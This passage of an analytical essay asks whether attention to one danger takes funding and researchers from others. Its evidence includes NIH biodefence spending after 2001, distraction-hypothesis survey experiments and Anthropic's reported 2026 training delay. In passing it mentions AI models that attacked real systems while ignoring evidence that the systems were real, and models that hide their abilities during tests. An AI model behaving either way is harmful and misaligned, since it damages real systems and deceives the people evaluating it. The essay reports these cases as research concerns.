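In the United States, renewed concern helped the institute less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted in June 2026 to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. Authorising funding does not itself provide the money, and within a month the centre had lost its director. Attention to a danger evidently isn't enough without an institution that can act on it.

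On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, but the break-ins may have influenced it, since by then Anthropic had spent months studying why its models had ignored evidence that they were attacking real systems.

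This is a rare case of a company accepting a commercial cost partly to address a hard failure mode. The cost may be small, however. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. Tightening access to a model has a clear end point, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a model reliably notice that the network it is attacking is real.

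## Whether attention to one threat takes effort away from another

The claim depends on premise 4, that hard failure modes get less work than they would have without a wave of attention. AI budgets are a poor first test of this premise because most are only a few years old and many combine different threats. American research on infectious diseases has a longer record, which includes a sudden scare, detailed budgets from before and after it, and a public dispute over whether the scare took money from other work.

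### The anthrax letters and the microbiologists' protest

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence, which protects the public from biological weapons, rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. About a fifth of the 2005 money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds much of the country's research on microbes.

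In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to the director of NIH from 758 microbiologists who had received NIH grants or helped to award them. They called the shift in funding "a misdirection of NIH priorities" that took money from diseases of much greater importance to public health. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reported that one of them, Bonnie Bassler of Princeton, compared the five anthrax deaths with the millions of people who die of malaria, cholera and other infections. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists, who worked at NIH, later joined the criticism.

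The letter's main organiser, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, had counted grants before and after the policy change. The last column below adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change in yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons, such as anthrax | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
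| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes, which scientists study to learn how microbes work in general | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

In *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID rejected the letter's conclusion, objecting that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. That is true, but the yearly averages still fell.

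Its other objections are more serious. Ebright's count covered grants that went through four of NIH's review panels, but the institute's grants for research on how bacteria work went through 21 panels in 2000 and 30 in 2004. If some of this work had moved to other panels, the count would show a decline even if the total had grown.

Ebright also identified the subjects of grants by searching a database of grant summaries. The institute pointed out that the word "plague" appears in more summaries than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. If a scientist started mentioning anthrax in applications after 2001, their grants could therefore move to a different row of the table even if their experiments stayed the same.

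If Ebright's figures are right, biodefence gained about 108 grants a year while the other two groups together lost about 51. At most, then, about half of the new biodefence grants replaced grants in the other two groups.

### What the institute's budget shows

NIAID said that the biodefence money was new and had taken nothing from other research. It published these figures:

| Fiscal year | Biodefence | Other research | Other research as a share | Grants for other research |
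|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 98% | 3,242 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 92% | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 68% | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 61% | 3,376 |
| 2005 | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 61% | 3,280 (estimate) |

Funding for other research grew by 32%, even though its share of the budget fell by more than a third. The insurance company's checks for underpayment likewise get a smaller share of a larger total when they receive $500,000. If the cost of research rose by 4% a year, the real increase in research funding was about 13%. Whether one agrees with the microbiologists or the institute depends on whether one measures priorities by share of the budget or by dollars.

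Counting the grants gives a third answer. Their number rose by 7% up to 2003 and then fell by 6%, ending only about 1% above its 2001 level. Funding for them kept rising, from $1,324 million in 2001 to $1,622 million in 2005, but the average grant also grew, from about $408,000 a year to $495,000. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant while its budget was levelling off.

The institute's count is also slow to show a change because it covers every grant the institute was supporting, and most of these began in earlier years. In 2004 the institute supported 3,376 grants outside biodefence but awarded only 845. A drop in new awards would therefore hurt scientists starting out long before it much affected the total. Carol Gross, a microbiologist who signed the letter, told UCSF that it had become "very, very difficult for young people entering the field", although Gross was still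 getting grants.

The best way to test whether biodefence crowded out other funding is to compare NIAID with the rest of NIH, which received little of the biodefence money. Between 2001 and 2005, spending on everything except biodefence rose by 32% at NIAID and 31% across NIH as a whole. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other research, that research should have grown more slowly than research across NIH.

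Comparing one part of NIH with another would miss a loss that affected research throughout the agency. NIH's budget growth slowed sharply after 2003, and Congress might have given the agency more money if it had not just paid for biodefence.

Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, argued that the government had already decided to spend the money on biodefence and would have given it to other departments if NIH had not taken it. This is plausible, since about four-fifths of federal spending on civilian biodefence went elsewhere. But Fauci led the agency that received the money, and there is no way to test what the government would otherwise have done.

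### Did the scientists move?

New funding for one threat can still draw researchers away from work on others. In 2001 biodefence accounted for 3% of the research grants NIAID supported. By 2004 it attracted about a quarter of applications, estimated by dividing awards by success rates (316 ÷ 0.259 ≈ 1,220 for biodefence and 845 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 3,600 for everything else). Biodefence applicants were only slightly more likely to succeed than other applicants, so enough scientists had applied to offset most of the advantage of the extra money.

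Some of these applicants were probably new to research, and others may have been seeking biodefence grants in addition to their usual ones. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, the institute did not deny it, but said they were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease. It said influenza specialists, for example, had taken up work on SARS, then a new disease, without harming influenza research.

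The biodefence label also covered a lot of research on common diseases. The institute's list had more than 50 organisms, including Salmonella, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for tuberculosis research rose by 105% and for malaria by 40%, partly because the whole NIH budget was growing. Officials used money meant for rare diseases to fund work on common ones, much as security chiefs use interest in AI to pay for access controls.

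Research on model microbes comes closest to being displaced outright, because its benefits are distant and hard to explain to Congress. The evidence on it is also the most disputed. The institute said that grants for bacterial physiology, counted across all the panels, rose considerably, but some of that increase may have been for work on anthrax and its relatives.

Neither the microbiologists nor the institute tracked individual scientists, so neither could show whether biodefence had taken people from other work. They would have needed to know what the new grant holders had studied before 2001 and who, if anyone, had continued that research.

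### The distraction hypothesis

The best-known version of premise 4 for AI is the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

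Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. Their effects on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group, were less clear:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
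| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses tested, because someone who runs many tests will find some differences by chance. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

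Only the rating of impact in the second experiment supports the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the result should not be dismissed. But the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a small increase. The simple average of the two results is a slight drop of about 0.16 points.

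The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had believed the distraction hypothesis. After the study appeared, he said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the distraction had affected neither people's opinions nor the groups that lobby for policy. As an example, he cited President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had benefited both safety and ethics campaigners.

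### Why public concern is not a budget

People in a survey can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a foundation with $10 million to grant can spend more on one danger only by spending less on others. The experiments also measured opinions after people had read five short news items, whereas a minister may hear about the same danger every week for a year and then have to choose what to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

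The experiments also have little bearing on Wei Dai's version of the claim, because most people have never heard of the obscure problems in catastrophic risk research that Dai considers neglected.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look for signs of distraction in how institutions behave. According to the distraction argument they examine, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' public statements and politicians' laws toward the future. These effects then draw attention away from present harms.

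One analysis found little support for any step in the argument that talk of extinction from AI takes effort away from its current harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

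This is good evidence that politicians did not abandon present harms, but it can't show whether they would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Laws are also a weak guide to spending, since a legislature can pass ten bills more easily than it can find money for ten research programmes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. People worried about present harms may want to spend money on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk, so not all of them were neutral about the conclusion.

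### Limited worry and limited attention

Psychologists have studied a more general form of this idea, called the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people can only worry so much, so a new danger makes them less concerned about old ones. Researchers could test it during the COVID-19 pandemic, which became an enormous new worry within weeks.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, their concern about its effect on themselves and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, three months into a lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

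The topics people discussed changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The number of such tweets could have stayed the same only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that people in the United States, Italy and China paid less attention to climate change as COVID-19 took up more of their attention and worry, but they did not worry about climate change less. Sisco and colleagues therefore suggest that attention may be limited even if worry isn't.

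Other research is less clear. According to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, some studies have found that worry about climate change falls during wars. Earlier work found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate. By 2020, climate change may have become too familiar for a new crisis to displace concern about it. If so, a less familiar problem, such as AI models that hide their abilities during tests, could lose more attention.

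The difference between worry and attention helps explain how premise 4 could be true even though the distraction hypothesis fails in surveys. After news of an AI break-in, a minister can stay just as worried about deceptive models but spend the next three meetings on hacking, and the minister's survey answers would not show the change.

### What it costs to redirect a researcher

New funding draws more people out of other fields when scientists can change subjects easily. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tested how easily they do so, using NIH's requests for applications on particular topics. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on even slightly different topics.

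In an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that NIH had to offer four times as much money, an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference". As an example of a small change, the American Council on Science and Health describes a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and methods. The published abstract no longer gives the $1 million figure, so the general finding is safer to rely on.

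A scientist's decision to apply for a grant depends much more on how similar the topic is to their earlier work than on the size of the grant. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work is closest to the topic affects that decision roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

*The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025 by Ryan Hill and colleagues, found across millions of papers and patents that the further researchers moved from their previous subjects, the less impact their new work had on average. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also affected scientists who turned to COVID-19. Such a move can still be worthwhile, because in a pandemic even a modest contribution may be worth more than an excellent paper on something else.

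These findings suggest that new money attracts fewer experienced people than you would expect from the amount. But those it does attract will mostly come from neighbouring subjects, which makes the microbiologists' complaint more plausible. Someone who studies harmless bacteria can switch to studying anthrax far more easily than a heart surgeon can, so basic microbiology could lose people even while its funding grew.

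Counting the people who left may also understate the loss. Myers found that more productive scientists tend to pursue targeted grants, which may more than repay the extra cost to the funder. But those scientists would also be harder to replace in the work they left. ACSH reports that many of them returned to their main interests when the grant ended. People with temporary grants may therefore return to their earlier work after a wave, unlike the insurance company's checker, who has a permanent post in the fraud team.

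Warnings of AI catastrophe probably haven't drawn many researchers away from bias and other present harms, because switching fields is difficult. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of research collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The two fields had similar numbers of papers, so the figure would have been closer to half if researchers had collaborated at random. Researchers who rarely collaborate across the two fields probably don't often move between them either, although people can move without collaborating first. Silva disputes how Roytburg and Miller classified papers, so the exact percentage is doubtful.

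By this reasoning, Dai's version of the claim is more plausible. A researcher who develops theories of goal-directed systems could move into the fashionable parts of AI safety much more easily than a researcher on racial bias could. For funding, Thais's version may be the stronger one. A foundation can move a grant from work on bias to work on extinction without retraining anyone, so Thais's complaint about unequal funding could be right even if no researcher changed fields.

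### When crowding out is likely

Adding a new priority to a fixed budget almost certainly takes money from other work, and the effect depends on how much the new priority receives. AI averaged 3% of security spending in the IANS survey. A company with a flat budget would give up little other work to spend that share, but would have to give up ten times as much to spend 30%.

New funding for one threat avoids taking effort from another only if it can buy what the work needs, such as trained staff. Suppose ten insurance companies each create ten posts for specialists in cloned voices, and universities train 60 suitable people a year. If the companies fill all 100 posts within a year, 40 people must come from existing jobs. If a quarter of those 40 used to check claims models for errors, that work loses ten people, even though no company has cut its budget for it. If the companies allow two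 years, universities can train 120 people, and the companies can fill every post without taking anyone from another job.

When people move to a new threat, shared methods reduce the harm to the work they leave. An influenza specialist who works on SARS may learn something useful about influenza, and a tool that finds deception in a model during a hacking test may also find it elsewhere. Neighbouring subjects lose the most people because switching from them is easiest, but they are also the most likely to benefit from what those people learn, which partly offsets the loss. Christiano's argument that better-understood problems can be prerequisites for obscure ones depends on this kind of transfer. Transfer is weakest when the new work is routine, such as running the same tests on every new model.

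Conditions in academic AI research mostly favour work on one threat growing without taking effort from work on others. Most of the new safety papers came from outside the specialist organisations, so other machine-learning researchers or new students probably wrote them. Any researchers who moved to safety from another subject were more likely to have left image recognition than the study of deceptive models.

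The British AI Security Institute's core budget was nearly flat, so its new work on crime may have displaced its planned work on bias, although the government presented the change as a political choice. Its alignment research, however, received extra outside funding and grew.

Crowding out is most likely at the leading AI companies. They have plenty of money, but few people know their newest models well enough to investigate them, and those people have limited computing power and must meet release dates. Suppose six people have four weeks to test a model before its release, which gives them 24 person-weeks. If a break-in makes the news and their managers add a hacking test that takes eight person-weeks, the team has a third less time for everything else. It will probably keep the tests required for release and drop the open-ended search for problems that nobody has identified yet.

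Anthropic's six-week delay would ease that pressure by giving the same people more time. But AI companies rarely publish how their safety staff divide their hours, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra weeks go to the search or to more hacking tests.
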